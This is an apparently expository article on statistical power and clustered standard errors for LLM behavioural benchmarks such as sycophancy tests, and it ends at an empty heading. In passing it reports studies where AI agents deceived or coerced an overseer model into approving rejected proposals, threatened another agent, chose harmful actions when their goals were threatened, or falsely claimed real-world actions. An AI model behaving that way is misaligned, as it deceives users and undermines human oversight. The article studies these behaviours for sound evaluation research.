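# Power analysis by simulation for LLM behavioural benchmarks: scenarios, conversations and generalisation

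## Scenarios, conversations and statistical power

A behavioural benchmark is a standard test of how a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acts in situations where it could act well or badly. Researchers put the model into a situation, let a conversation run, and record whether it showed a particular behaviour, such as lying or dropping a correct answer because the user objected. Developers use the results to compare versions of a model, and outside researchers use them to compare models from different firms. Statistical power is the probability that such a comparison detects a true difference of a stated size. It depends on how many situations the researchers write and how many conversations they run in each, and they have to choose both numbers in advance. Researchers can work out power by simulation, in which they repeatedly generate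 artificial results with a known difference built in and count how often the planned analysis detects it.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) describes a typical test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. A user presents a business whose costs and revenues do not add up. The model criticises the numbers, and the user then claims experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it abandons it because of the claimed experience. Another language model, the judge, reads the finished conversation and scores it from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more is a pass. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 situations covering many behaviours, and pass rates ranged from 42.8% to 90.0%.

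### Conversations, cells and scenarios

A scenario is one distinct situation in a benchmark, such as a user insisting that antibiotics cure influenza. The benchmark tests systems. A system is a model together with its prompt and settings, since the same model can behave quite differently under new instructions. A conversation is one run of one system through one scenario. A model's wording is partly random, so a system may correct the user in one conversation and agree in the next, even in the same scenario. Many researchers therefore repeat each scenario. All the conversations that one system has in one scenario form a cell. With N scenarios and R conversations per cell, each system has N × R conversations.

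Conversations are therefore grouped into cells, and cells into scenarios. Each scenario has one cell for each system tested on it.

The layers matter because a model's behaviour can differ greatly between scenarios. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models in a protective role claim to take real-world actions that they cannot take, such as calling the police. Eight models each went through each of 17 short scenarios 100 times. Claude Sonnet 5 made such claims in about 38% of its conversations, but in 16 of the 17 scenarios its rate was within ten points of 0% or 100%, so the average is far from its rate in almost every scenario. Lee built these scenarios to contrast with one another (in some a victim recounts an incident, in others the parties argue in real time), and a benchmark of more similar scenarios would presumably show less spread.

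Smaller changes to the situation matter too. In *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark of whether models admit to being AI when asked, the phrasing of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure in text conversations. The choice of model accounted for 18%, even though the models' disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%.

### Standard error, false positives and power

If a team reruns a benchmark with new scenarios of the same kind and new conversations, the two pass rates will differ somewhat. The standard error measures how much the pass rate typically varies by chance across such runs. This definition treats the scenarios as a sample from a larger collection that nobody has written down. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in any language model test the same way.

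If 100 conversations have independent yes-or-no outcomes and the true rate is 30%, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the observed rate.

Outcomes are independent if knowing one does not help predict another. Conversations in the same cell usually fail this condition because their outcomes tend to be alike. This resemblance within groups is called clustering. If a pollster interviews all ten members of each of ten households, the 100 answers carry less information than 100 answers from strangers, because relatives tend to vote alike. If relatives always agreed, the poll would carry only as much information as ten answers from strangers. Similarly, the standard error for 100 conversations spread evenly over ten scenarios depends on how alike the repeats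 are. At a true rate of 30%, it lies between 4.6 percentage points, if repeated conversations are no more alike than conversations from different scenarios, and 14.5 points, if every repeat of a scenario ends the same way.

Repeated runs of the same test item can give very similar results. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between test items rather than between repeats of one item. Behaviour in conversation may well be less consistent than success at programming. Clusters also arise without repetition, for instance when several questions are about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that accounting for the clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

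Two systems with the same true rate will hardly ever get the same score, so analysts need a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to put down to chance. They conventionally set the rule so that 5% of comparisons between equal systems give a false positive, meaning that the analyst finds a difference where none exists. The rule depends on the standard error, and if an analyst understates the standard error threefold, as on DROP, the false positive rate rises to about 50%.

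A pooled analysis invites this mistake because it treats every conversation as independent, whichever scenario it came from. Researchers still use it, sometimes knowingly. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether AI agents take animal welfare into account when they book trips. It has 13 base scenarios with four variants each and runs each variant three times, which makes 156 observations per model. Its statistical test treats all 156 as independent. The paper acknowledges that the three runs produce mild clustering and that its p-values may slightly understate the uncertainty. The understatement may be more than slight, since the four variants of a base scenario probably resemble each other too, which would make clusters of twelve observations rather than three.

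Power is the probability that a test detects a difference when one exists. If one system gives in to users 10 percentage points more often than another, and the standard error of the measured difference is 5 points, a test at the usual 5% level will detect the difference only about half the time. With a standard error of 3.6 points, it will do so about 80% of the time, the customary target. A nonsignificant result from a low-power study is easy to misread as "no difference", when the test may only have been too imprecise to detect one.

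### How current benchmarks spend their conversations

There is no settled practice for choosing N and R. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, is at one extreme, with thousands of scenarios and only one conversation per scenario for each target model. The benchmark measures how AI models affect their users' wellbeing. It has 809 metrics, each a single behaviour that is either desirable, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, or harmful, such as encouraging excessive use. A language model wrote three base scenarios per metric, each with a teenage and an adult version, giving 4,854 scenarios. Another model plays the user for up to six turns, following a plan that puts pressure on the target at chosen moments, and a judge model then decides whether the behaviour occurred. With ten target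 models, there are 48,540 conversations in all.

With R = 1, each cell holds a single pass or fail, so nobody can tell whether a model that fails in a scenario always fails there or does so one time in three. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues repeated conversations in a validation check, but only three times, on 48 scenarios and three of the target models.

Even when each scenario is run only once, the outcomes are not independent, because the six scenarios for a metric all test the same behaviour and all ten models face them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole metrics, with all their conversations, to measure how much the results vary. The models passed 68.7% of evaluations on desirable behaviours, with a 95% interval from 66.2% to 71.0%. Treating the same 27,600 conversations as independent would have given an interval of roughly 68.2% to 69.2%, less than a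 quarter as wide.

Other studies use fewer scenarios and collect more responses to each. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that choose harmful actions when their goals are threatened. It pairs five kinds of threat with seven industries, giving 35 scenarios, and collects 25 responses per scenario from each of ten models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether describing the same options as gains or as losses changes a model's choice. It starts from four original scenarios and four mirrored versions of them, varies the wording of the originals and the amount of information the model may consult, and runs every combination 30 times.

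| Study | Scenarios | Conversations per cell | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 4,854 (two versions of 2,427) | 1 | 4,854 |
| *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* | 52 (four variants of 13) | 3 | 156 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 35 | 25 | 875 |
| *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* | 64 combinations built on 4 originals and 4 mirrored versions | 30 | 1,920 |
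| Lee | 17 | 100 | 1,700 |

The totals in the last column are a poor guide to the design. The framing study and Lee's study each have more conversations per model than AM-Bench but fewer distinct situations. The designs differ partly because the aims differ. A study of how wording affects one decision has reason to repeat that decision many times, whereas ImpactBench is meant to cover a wide range of situations. The right design is less obvious for a team that only wants to know which of two systems behaves better.

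### Two systems and a false claim

For example, systems A and B face the same scenarios, and in each one a user insists on a particular false claim. A conversation counts as 1 if the system gives in and 0 otherwise.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour in seven models. They put each question to a model several times without pressure and kept only the questions it answered consistently. A simulated user then argued for a different answer. They counted a concession only if the model adopted the user's answer, and recorded hedges, refusals and switches to a third answer separately. The example counts concessions the same way, but covers only users who are wrong. As Basta and colleagues point out, a low rate of giving in does not prove good judgement, because a system that never changes its answer would also reject valid corrections.

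A gives in 30% of the time and B 20%, averaged over scenarios. These rates are plausible for fairly firm systems. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) found in *FIGS* that eight leading models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of scenarios under an ordinary prompt.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of giving in | 30% | 20% |
| Between-scenario variance | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Within-cell variance | 0.12 | 0.12 |

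Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Between-scenario variance measures how much a system's true rate differs from one scenario to another. For A it is 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 30 percentage points around an average rate of 30%. Because rates cannot fall below zero, a spread this wide means that A gives in at least 60% of the time in some scenarios and rarely in others. B's rates vary less, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Within-cell variance measures how much outcomes differ when the same system repeats the same scenario, and it is 0.12 for both systems. The two variances add up to the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, which is 0.21 for A and 0.16 for B.

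The same scenarios also tend to be hard for both A and B, whose true rates correlate at 0.75 across scenarios. This correlation varies a good deal between real pairs of models. In Lee's results, Claude Sonnet 5's rates across the 17 scenarios correlate at 0.87 with Gemini 3.5 Flash's, 0.65 with GPT-5.6's, and only 0.34 with a Qwen3 model's. So 0.75 is a reasonable figure for two fairly similar systems, but not a safe assumption for an arbitrary pair.

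The correlation helps determine how much the true difference between A and B varies from scenario to scenario. The variance of this difference is called the scenario-by-system variance, ω² (omega squared). Here it is 0.09 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 points, while the average difference is only 10 points. So A gives in far more often than B in some scenarios, but in others B may give in as often as A, or more often.

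Suppose the team can run 1,000 conversations per system. With 20 scenarios and 50 conversations in each cell, the standard error of the estimated rate in a typical cell would be about 5 percentage points. With 200 scenarios and 5 conversations in each cell, it would be about 15 points, but the team would see A and B in ten times as many situations. Which design is better for finding out whether B really gives in less often than A?

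## The scenarios a result is meant to cover

The choice between 20 and 200 scenarios depends on whether the team wants to say that B gave in less often than A in the scenarios tested, or that B gives in less often than A whenever users insist on false claims.

The two designs are equally good for the narrower statement. The only uncertainty comes from the randomness of individual conversations, and both designs have 1,000 conversations per system, so both give a standard error of the difference of √((0.12 + 0.12) / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The broader statement has a second source of uncertainty, because the team could have written different scenarios. The difference between A and B varies across scenarios with variance ω² = 0.04, which adds 0.04 / N to the variance of the estimated difference when there are N scenarios. The standard error is then 4.7 points for 20 scenarios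 and 2.1 points for 200.

Suppose two teams each write 20 scenarios of this kind and run enough conversations that random variation within a scenario hardly matters. One team could easily find a difference of 6 points and the other 13, and both would be right about their own scenarios.

### Three kinds of claim

An existence claim states that a system can show a behaviour. A fixed-set claim gives a rate, or a difference between two rates, for the scenarios in the benchmark. A population claim gives a rate or a difference for scenarios of that kind, including those nobody has written yet. Only population claims need generalisation power, the probability of detecting a true difference that holds across scenarios like those tested.

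One correctly scored conversation can establish an existence claim. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one AI agent can sway another by persuasion, deception or coercion. In some of their environments, an attacking agent asks an overseer to approve something the overseer has grounds to reject. In another, two agents negotiate a meeting time. When instructed to coerce, Claude Opus 4.6 threatened the other agent with a bad review or report in only 17 of 2,221 runs, all in the meeting negotiation, but those runs are enough to show that the model can make such threats.

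The opposite claim, that a system never does something, is much harder to support. It covers every scenario, so it is a population claim, even though it sounds like the simple negation of an existence claim. A team that had tested Claude Opus 4.6 only on requests for approval would have seen almost no threats, however many conversations it ran. If a behaviour occurs in only 5% of scenarios, a benchmark of 20 randomly chosen scenarios will include none of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Running more conversations in the same 20 scenarios does not lower that probability, but using 200 scenarios lowers it to less than one in 10,000.

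Fixed-set claims are useful when the scenarios tested are the only ones of interest. For example, a developer may keep a list of 20 incidents in which an earlier version of a system gave in to users, and want to know whether the new version still does so in those 20. Running more conversations per scenario then makes the answer more precise, and the number of scenarios doesn't limit how precise it can get.

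Most published comparisons are worded more broadly than the scenarios they tested. A reader who learns that one model is less sycophantic than another will take this to be about sycophancy in general, and has no interest in the particular false claims the researchers happened to choose. If the analysis covers only those claims, its standard error does not measure the uncertainty in the broader conclusion.

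### Treating a sample as the whole

Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models existed. Suppose researchers want to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, so they test several hundred people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The chosen nouns may be quicker to recognise only because they happen to be shorter or more familiar. With several hundred participants, the researchers can be nearly certain that people recognise these nouns faster than these verbs, but a different 20 of each might give the opposite result.

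In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised researchers for treating the words in their experiments as if they were the whole language, and then drawing conclusions about the language. They already treated their participants as a sample of people. Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Analysts treat something as a fixed effect if a repeat of the study would have to use the same thing, and as a random effect if the repeat could use a fresh sample.

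The resulting error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulation to estimate how often the usual tests give false positives. In extreme cases the rate was at least ten times the intended one, so a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them at least half the time. They also found that tests that allow for variation in both people and words are very conservative when the words differ little, and so miss true effects. Treating scenarios as a sample therefore carries a risk of missing true effects, and the size of that risk depends on how much the scenarios differ.

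In a benchmark, conversations take the place of participants. They are cheap to generate, so it is easy to collect thousands on a handful of scenarios. Models' responses also often vary less than people's, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that this can inflate statistical power and make effects look larger than they are.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic, applies Clark's argument to language models. It describes how psycholinguists adopted mixed-effects models, regressions that estimate the effect of interest together with the variation between people and between items. The remedy works only if the regression includes the variation that matters. The workflow paper gives a short program for such an analysis. Its basic version allows some scenarios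 to score higher than others overall but assumes that the experimental condition has the same effect in all of them. The paper adds that analysts may need to let the effect vary between scenarios too.

That addition is essential for comparing A and B. An analysis that lets scenarios differ in difficulty but not in the gap between the systems sets ω² to zero. With 20 scenarios and 50 conversations per cell, it would give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference, but the correct figure for a population claim is 4.7. The analyst would commit Clark's fallacy despite using a random effect for scenarios.

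Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument from words to everything in a study that the researchers could have done differently without changing their question, including the task, the instructions, the laboratory and the experimenter. Yarkoni's main example is a large replication of verbal overshadowing, the finding that people who describe a culprit's face in words are later worse at recognising it. Researchers at 31 sites tested more than 2,000 participants and concluded that the effect was robust, but every participant had watched the same video of the same culprit and chosen from the same line-up.

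Nobody can estimate from a single video how much the effect varies between videos, so Yarkoni reran the analysis with assumed values. With an assumed variance of 0.05 between videos, below the 0.075 estimated between sites, the 95% interval for the effect already included zero. The data from the 2,000 participants gave a quite precise estimate of the effect, but only for the one video they watched.

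If we took this reasoning to its limit, we could never draw a general conclusion, because no study can vary everything. Yarkoni accepts that some factors matter more than others and does not expect researchers to model what participants had for breakfast three days earlier. For behavioural benchmarks, the scenario is surely the first factor to worry about, because the rates in the earlier examples varied so widely between scenarios.

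Repeating a study with the same materials does not help show whether its result holds for other materials. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of research on "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all of that research used one set of decision problems, which later proved highly unrepresentative. The paper recommends that replications use new, and often more, stimuli as well as new participants. A team that reruns its 20 scenarios and gets the same gap between A and B has confirmed its fixed-set claim but learned almost nothing new about other scenarios.

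### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

The statistics of random effects assume random sampling, but nobody samples benchmark scenarios at random. The larger collection that Miller's standard errors assume is hypothetical, so no benchmark author can draw from it. Authors write the scenarios they can think of, or have a language model write them, and discard the ones that seem unrealistic or too easy. For FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario. When a reference model failed on only one version, they kept that one. It is unclear what population such a collection represents.

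Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, goes further and rejects the aim of making the chosen stimuli resemble the unchosen ones. With Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, Simonsohn argues that psychologists have pursued this aim since the 1960s, when they should have made sure that effects arise for the hypothesised reason. On this view, five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough, and researchers should look at the result for each one instead of relying on the average.

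Reanalyses of two studies found that effects varied widely between stimuli. In the first, which used 20 pairs of short stories, people on average found it clearly more acceptable to reveal a secret misdeed if it was intentional, but nearly half the pairs did not show this effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cuts himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that readers who would reveal the deliberate case wanted to get him help. The second study reported that a Black partner's expansive "power pose" made no difference to how often people chose them for a task, with averages of 23% and 22%. But the pose had a significant effect for about half the individual partners, making some more likely to be chosen and others less likely. One was chosen 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an open one.

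The advice to look at each scenario applies unchanged to benchmarks. Two systems with equal average rates may still behave very differently in most scenarios, which a deployer would want to know. The advice to use five to ten stimuli is harder to apply. Simonsohn is concerned with experiments that test an explanation, such as whether a user's claimed expertise causes a system to give in. A team choosing between A and B needs to know which gives in less often overall, so the average is the quantity of interest. The true difference between them is 10 points, and the choice of scenarios alone would contribute a standard error of 6.3 points to the measured difference with ten scenarios, or 8.9 points with five.

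The two aims also conflict less than they seem to. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl point out that using too few stimuli threatens construct validity as well, meaning that the study may not measure what it is meant to measure. If every scenario involves a medical claim, a system that keeps its position may be cautious about medicine but easily swayed on everything else.

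The population is most defensibly defined as the scenarios that the same procedure would produce if repeated. A team that generates scenarios with a particular model, prompt and filter can run the procedure again and get a new set. The standard error for a claim about this population is therefore well defined, even though no one sampled from the real world. This definition requires a repeatable procedure. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, a journal article by Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, describes the selection of stimuli in psychology as typically "unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible". They propose dividing the possible stimuli into categories and sampling from each by a documented procedure. Benchmark authors who generate scenarios by program already do most of this.

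A population defined like this may differ considerably from the situations real users create. Selecting scenarios for failure raises the failure rate, so a rate of 30% on a filtered benchmark is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The filter can also distort comparisons between models. If the reference model is closely related to model A, the benchmark will over-represent scenarios where A fails, and model B will look better than it should. Adding scenarios does not correct these biases, because the new ones pass through the same filter.

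The population standard error is therefore best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty about real use. If a difference between A and B might well vanish when the same team writes new scenarios by the same recipe, there is little reason to expect it among actual users. Someone who rejects even this much of the population idea can still make a claim about the fixed set of scenarios, but has to word it as one. The lack of random sampling calls for more caution about broad claims and does not justify attaching the 1.5-point standard error to them.

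### Counting independent scenarios

N in these calculations is the number of independent scenarios, and a benchmark's advertised size is often much larger. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants that serve several people at once, such as a family arguing about a detour on the way to the airport. Its 800 cases come from 100 base scenarios, each in eight versions with a smaller or larger group, cleaner or more natural speech, and fewer or more follow-up demands.

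The eight versions are a good way to study those three conditions. Every scenario occurs with both group sizes, so differences in difficulty between scenarios cancel out when the sizes are compared. Lin and colleagues found that larger groups lowered success across the capable systems. The versions are less useful for estimating an overall success rate. The best system succeeded in 62.24% of the 392 cases that involve no external tools, which come from 49 base scenarios. The standard error of that rate lies between 2.4 points, if all 392 outcomes are independent, and 6.9 points, if the eight versions of a scenario always succeed or fail together.

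Paraphrases and personas raise the same issue. The team testing A and B could have ten different characters insist on each of 20 false claims and call the result 200 scenarios. If the character makes no difference to how the systems behave, five conversations with each of the ten characters are equivalent to 50 conversations on one claim. The standard error for a conclusion about the population is then 4.7 points, as with 20 scenarios, rather than the 2.1 points it would be with 200 separate scenarios. If characters matter a great deal, the standard error will be lower than 4.7 points, but the benchmark still covers only 20 false claims.

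As a practical test, two cases belong in the same group if changing the idea behind one would have changed the other as well. The ten versions of a claim about antibiotics therefore belong in one group. Two separate claims, that antibiotics cure influenza and that they cure colds, are borderline, because a system that has learned one fact about viruses will probably resist both. When in doubt, it is safer to put the cases in one group and estimate from the data how alike they are.

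Clustered standard errors do this. Miller starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for pairs of results within the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If two questions in a group both score above the average, or both below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If the scores in a group are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error is right. If all the scores in each group agree, each group counts as about one question.

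Miller applied this to DROP, RACE-H and MGSM. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has the same school mathematics questions in ten languages. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, so dividing the number of questions by the squared ratio of the two standard errors gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

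| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is little more than a third as large. Nobody could have predicted this from the number of groups alone. Counting each group as one question would have underestimated the effective sample size of all three tests, and that of RACE-H by a wide margin. MGSM is probably the closest to a benchmark of paraphrases, and its ten translations of each question provide about as much information as three independent questions.

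The same method works for comparing two systems, A and B, with the difference between their scores in place of the score. If every scenario has the same number of conversations, a simpler method gives nearly the same answer. The analyst averages the difference between A and B over all versions and repeats of each independent scenario, then calculates the standard error of these averages as if they were ordinary measurements. The workflow paper, following Miller, recommends comparing models item by item partly because the conclusion then depends on the number of independent items. Both methods need a reasonable number of independent scenarios, because they estimate the variation between scenarios from the scenarios themselves.

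### Precise results from six scenarios

Smith and colleagues planned their study more carefully than most, using a power analysis by simulation. Three of their environments involve an overseer: a review of proposals against data protection rules (three scenarios), a code review (two) and a review of research methods (one). They paired each of six attacking models with each of three overseeing models, and ran each pair through every scenario 100 times with an instruction to influence the overseer and 100 times without. The total was 21,600 runs for each of persuasion, deception and coercion.

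With so many runs, the minimum detectable effect (the smallest true difference that the design detects with 80% power) was 2 percentage points for the overall effect of each kind of influence. It was 3 points in an analysis that kept only runs with a genuine attempt and so planned for 40 repeats instead of 100.

Instructing the attacker to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 points overall, well above the threshold, but the effect differed considerably between environments.

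| Environment | Scenarios | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection review | 3 | +16.2 | +36.9 | −0.6 |
| Code review | 2 | +27.4 | +31.4 | +13.9 |
| Research methods review | 1 | +10.4 | +13.6 | +8.6 |

The standard errors of these figures are all below 1 point, so the differences between environments are not noise. The regression behind the overall figure gives each scenario its own baseline approval rate but estimates one common effect of the instruction. Its standard error treats the runs as independent after adjusting for scenario and model pair. The regression therefore supports a fixed-set claim, that instructing the attacker to coerce raised approval by close to 6 points on average across these six scenarios and these pairs of models.

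These results support few conclusions about automated oversight in general. If the three environments were a random sample of review tasks, a rough estimate of the average effect of coercion would be 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −11 to +25. The interval is wide because three environments are too few to show how much a fourth might differ. Deception raised approval by at least 13 points in every environment, yet the same calculation gives an interval that extends slightly below zero. For deception, the consistent direction is probably better evidence than the interval, much as Simonsohn would argue, but the effect of coercion was not consistent in direction.

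The power analysis could not have revealed this, because it relied on a pilot in the data protection environment alone, which could not show how environments differ. From that pilot, the standard deviation of the effect of coercion between scenarios was estimated at about 2.4 points. Across the three environments, it was about 7 points.

Smith and colleagues do not make the broad claim. They report that coercion was the least consistent of the three kinds of influence. They also warn that capability levels do not transfer reliably between contexts, so evaluators should choose environments that resemble the intended deployment. A reader who sees only the 2-point minimum detectable effect could easily miss these limits. Running 1,000 repeats instead of 100 would reduce that minimum to well below 1 point, but the study would still have only six scenarios.

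## Variance between scenarios and within them

The source of the variation in outcomes determines whether adding another scenario is more useful than adding another batch of conversations. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the total variance is the sum of the variance between scenarios and the variance within them.

Let p be a system's true rate of giving in to the user in one scenario. This rate differs between scenarios and has average μ. Within a scenario, an outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The within-cell variance is the average of this quantity over scenarios, E[p(1 − p)], where E denotes an average. The between-scenario variance is the variance of p itself, Var(p) = E[p²] − μ². Adding the two gives

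Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] = (E[p²] − μ²) + (μ − E[p²]) = μ(1 − μ)

which is the variance of a single outcome in a randomly chosen scenario. For system A this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which matches 0.09 + 0.12.

The total variance depends only on the average rate, so if that rate stays the same, more variance between scenarios means less within them. The whole 0.21 would lie between scenarios if A always gave in on 30% of them and never on the rest, and within them if every scenario had the same 30% rate.

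Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, does not make a benchmark more precise. Miller considers a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so the within-question variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from random answering. At 0.2, most came from the choice of questions, and the total was about the same.

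### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation (ρ) is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios, which is 0.09 / 0.21 = 0.43 for A and 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25 for B. It also equals the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations in the same cell.

With N scenarios and R conversations in each, the variance of A's average rate is (0.09 + 0.12/R) / N. If all N × R conversations were independent, it would be 0.21 / (N × R). The ratio of the two is the design effect:

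design effect = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

For 20 scenarios with 10 conversations each, A's design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.43, or about 4.9. The 200 conversations give as much information about A's average rate as about 41 independent ones would, and the standard error is 7.1 percentage points instead of 3.2. For B, whose conversations within a scenario resemble each other less, the equivalent number is about 62.

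Even a low intraclass correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of ρ = 0.1 with 25 responses per group, where the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. It also cautions that the effective sample size is an approximation. Forty-one independent conversations would give the right variance for A's average, but not the right probabilities for every possible count of concessions. This matters most for rare behaviours, for which a beta-binomial model is better suited. It lets the true rate vary between scenarios according to a flexible distribution between 0 and 1.

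*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as if they were independent. The intraclass correlation by prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.15. The effective sample size was therefore about 1,716, and the paper acknowledges that its confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

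The intraclass correlation varies a lot between benchmarks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on each question up to 64 times. They found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from documents. They regard a high value as a sign of reliability, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation also rises.

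A high intraclass correlation means that one run shows fairly well which questions an agent can answer, but also that repeated runs add little to the estimate of the benchmark average. Requiring a high value before accepting an improvement also seems wrong. A system that gave in to users exactly 5% of the time in every scenario would have an intraclass correlation of zero and still be clearly better than A.

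Some published intraclass correlations are on the wrong scale for the design effect formula. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that process images as well as text, reports that differences between test items account for about 45% of the variance. That figure comes from a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a behaviour instead of its rate and fixes the residual variance at 3.29. If the behaviour occurs 50% of the time on average, the same spread between items corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.33 in the yes-or-no outcomes, and to a lower one if the behaviour is rarer.

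### Comparing two systems on the same scenarios

The between-scenario variances of A and B come mostly from some false claims being harder to resist than others. When both systems face the same scenarios, this shared difficulty cancels out. For example, a claim that makes both systems 20 percentage points more likely to give in doesn't change the difference between them.

What remains is the scenario-by-system variance ω², which is 0.04 for A and B. The randomness of individual conversations does not cancel, because A's conversations are independent of B's once the scenario is given, so the two within-cell variances add up to 0.24. The variance of the mean difference is therefore

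(ω² + 0.24/R) / N

In this formula, only the 0.24 term shrinks as R grows. If A and B were tested on different scenarios, the formula would use 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 in place of ω². The table compares the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, with those from a pooled analysis.

| Scenarios × conversations per cell | Same scenarios | Different scenarios | Pooled analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
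| 20 × 50 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 × 5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The pooled standard error is far too small for 20 scenarios and slightly too large for 1,000. Pooling ignores both the resemblance between repeats, which adds uncertainty, and the shared difficulty, which reduces it. For A and B, the pooled standard error is too large with up to three conversations per cell and too small with four or more.

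The design effect for a single system can therefore mislead when applied to a comparison. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, averaged 20 responses per prompt and had a design effect of 5.90, so its 2,400 responses gave about as much precision as 407 independent ones. It warns that this figure would correct comparisons between models in the wrong direction, because all the models answered the same prompts. The warning holds as long as each model answers each prompt only a few times. With many repeats, a comparison also needs a correction, though a smaller one than the single-system design effect implies.

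The Gemini audit gives a rough idea of how much the distinction matters. Its original test for differences between three generations of models gave a statistic of 294. Dividing by the design effect would reduce that to 57, but a test that compared the generations prompt by prompt gave 243. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that using the same prompts for every generation avoided most of the reduction implied by the design effect.

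The right design effect for a comparison uses the intraclass correlation of the differences. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, defines it this way. For A and B, this correlation is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.24) = 0.14, well below the value for either system alone. With 20 scenarios and 10 conversations per cell, the design effect is 2.3, so the 200 pairs of conversations carry as much information as about 88 independent pairs.

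These proportions are plausible for similar systems. Wang compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, and found that randomness in the models' answers usually added more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions did. On the mathematics test MATH500, with one answer per question, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from randomness in the answers. For A and B the ratio is √(0.04 / 0.24), or 0.41. Less similar systems have a larger ω². If the rates of A and B correlated at only 0.34, like those of two models in Lee's study of false claims of action, ω² would be 0.09.

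### Estimating the components from a pilot

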